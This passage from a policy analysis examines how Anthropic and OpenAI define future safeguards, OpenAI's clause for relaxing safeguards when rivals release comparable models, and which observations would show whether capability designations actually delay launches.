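If the policy works by setting out what staff should build next, it should describe the next safeguards in detail. Both companies have struggled to do this. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic launched Opus 4 without the detailed warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic has since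 stopped writing lists of controls for future levels because it found them too rigid. OpenAI's 2025 framework also left open which safeguards Critical models would need.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap may partly fill this gap, because it sets public goals with dates. One goal was an automated attack system, which Anthropic finished in October 2026, more than two months before the deadline. A nonbinding goal can therefore prompt early work. However, Anthropic itself chose this goal and judged that it had been met.

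### What if a rival does not wait?

Staff have less reason to prepare early if they expect the company to relax the requirement when the time comes. OpenAI could do so under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

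OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause for biology, where it strengthened its safeguards in 2026. But a rival could easily trigger it. Developers cannot make users of an open-weight model run classifiers, so the first such model to reach High in biology would trigger the clause. Bengio and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, open-weight models with the general ability of GPT-5, which OpenAI designated High in August 2025, should have appeared by about the summer of 2026. General ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, so this does not show that any of them reached High.

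There is a good argument for the clause. If anyone can download a dangerous model, keeping a similar one behind strict filters inconveniences honest scientists and protects few people. Zhu notes that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also lets the company consider how much risk it adds compared with its competitors. Anthropic allows itself a similar argument, although its board and an outside trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on it. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk against competitors, standards could fall across the industry, since each company could point to another that had already lowered its own.

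### What would tell the explanations apart?

The most useful observation would be a company postponing a launch because its biological safeguards had failed a test. This would show that the condition can delay a launch, which a long run of punctual launches cannot show. The table gives what this and three other observations would suggest about each explanation.

| Observation | Designations have become routine | Designations are working conditions | Designations prompt early safeguards |
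|---|---|---|---|
| A company postpones a launch because biological safeguards failed a test | Against | For | Little either way |
| A company launches after a failed test, or lowers the standard just before launch | For | Against | Against |
| Internal records show work on safeguards starting early because a threshold was near | Little either way | Little either way | For |
| A company withdraws a designation but keeps the safeguards | Little either way | Little either way | Against |

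Outsiders could see the last of these without the company's help, and Anthropic did keep the option of lifting ASL-3 from Opus 4. If a company decided that a model was harmless but kept the classifiers, it would be keeping them for some reason other than the designation.

The other three require access to internal records. If a company published the pass mark before testing and the result afterwards, outsiders could see a failed test even if the company fixed the problem in time. METR's staff have already studied Anthropic's research pace from inside the company, and evaluators with similar access could check when work on a safeguard began and whether a launch date moved because of it.

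Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change to their commitments and say whether it strengthens or weakens them. Outsiders could use the list to check whether a company had lowered a biological requirement in the weeks before launching a model that would otherwise have failed it.
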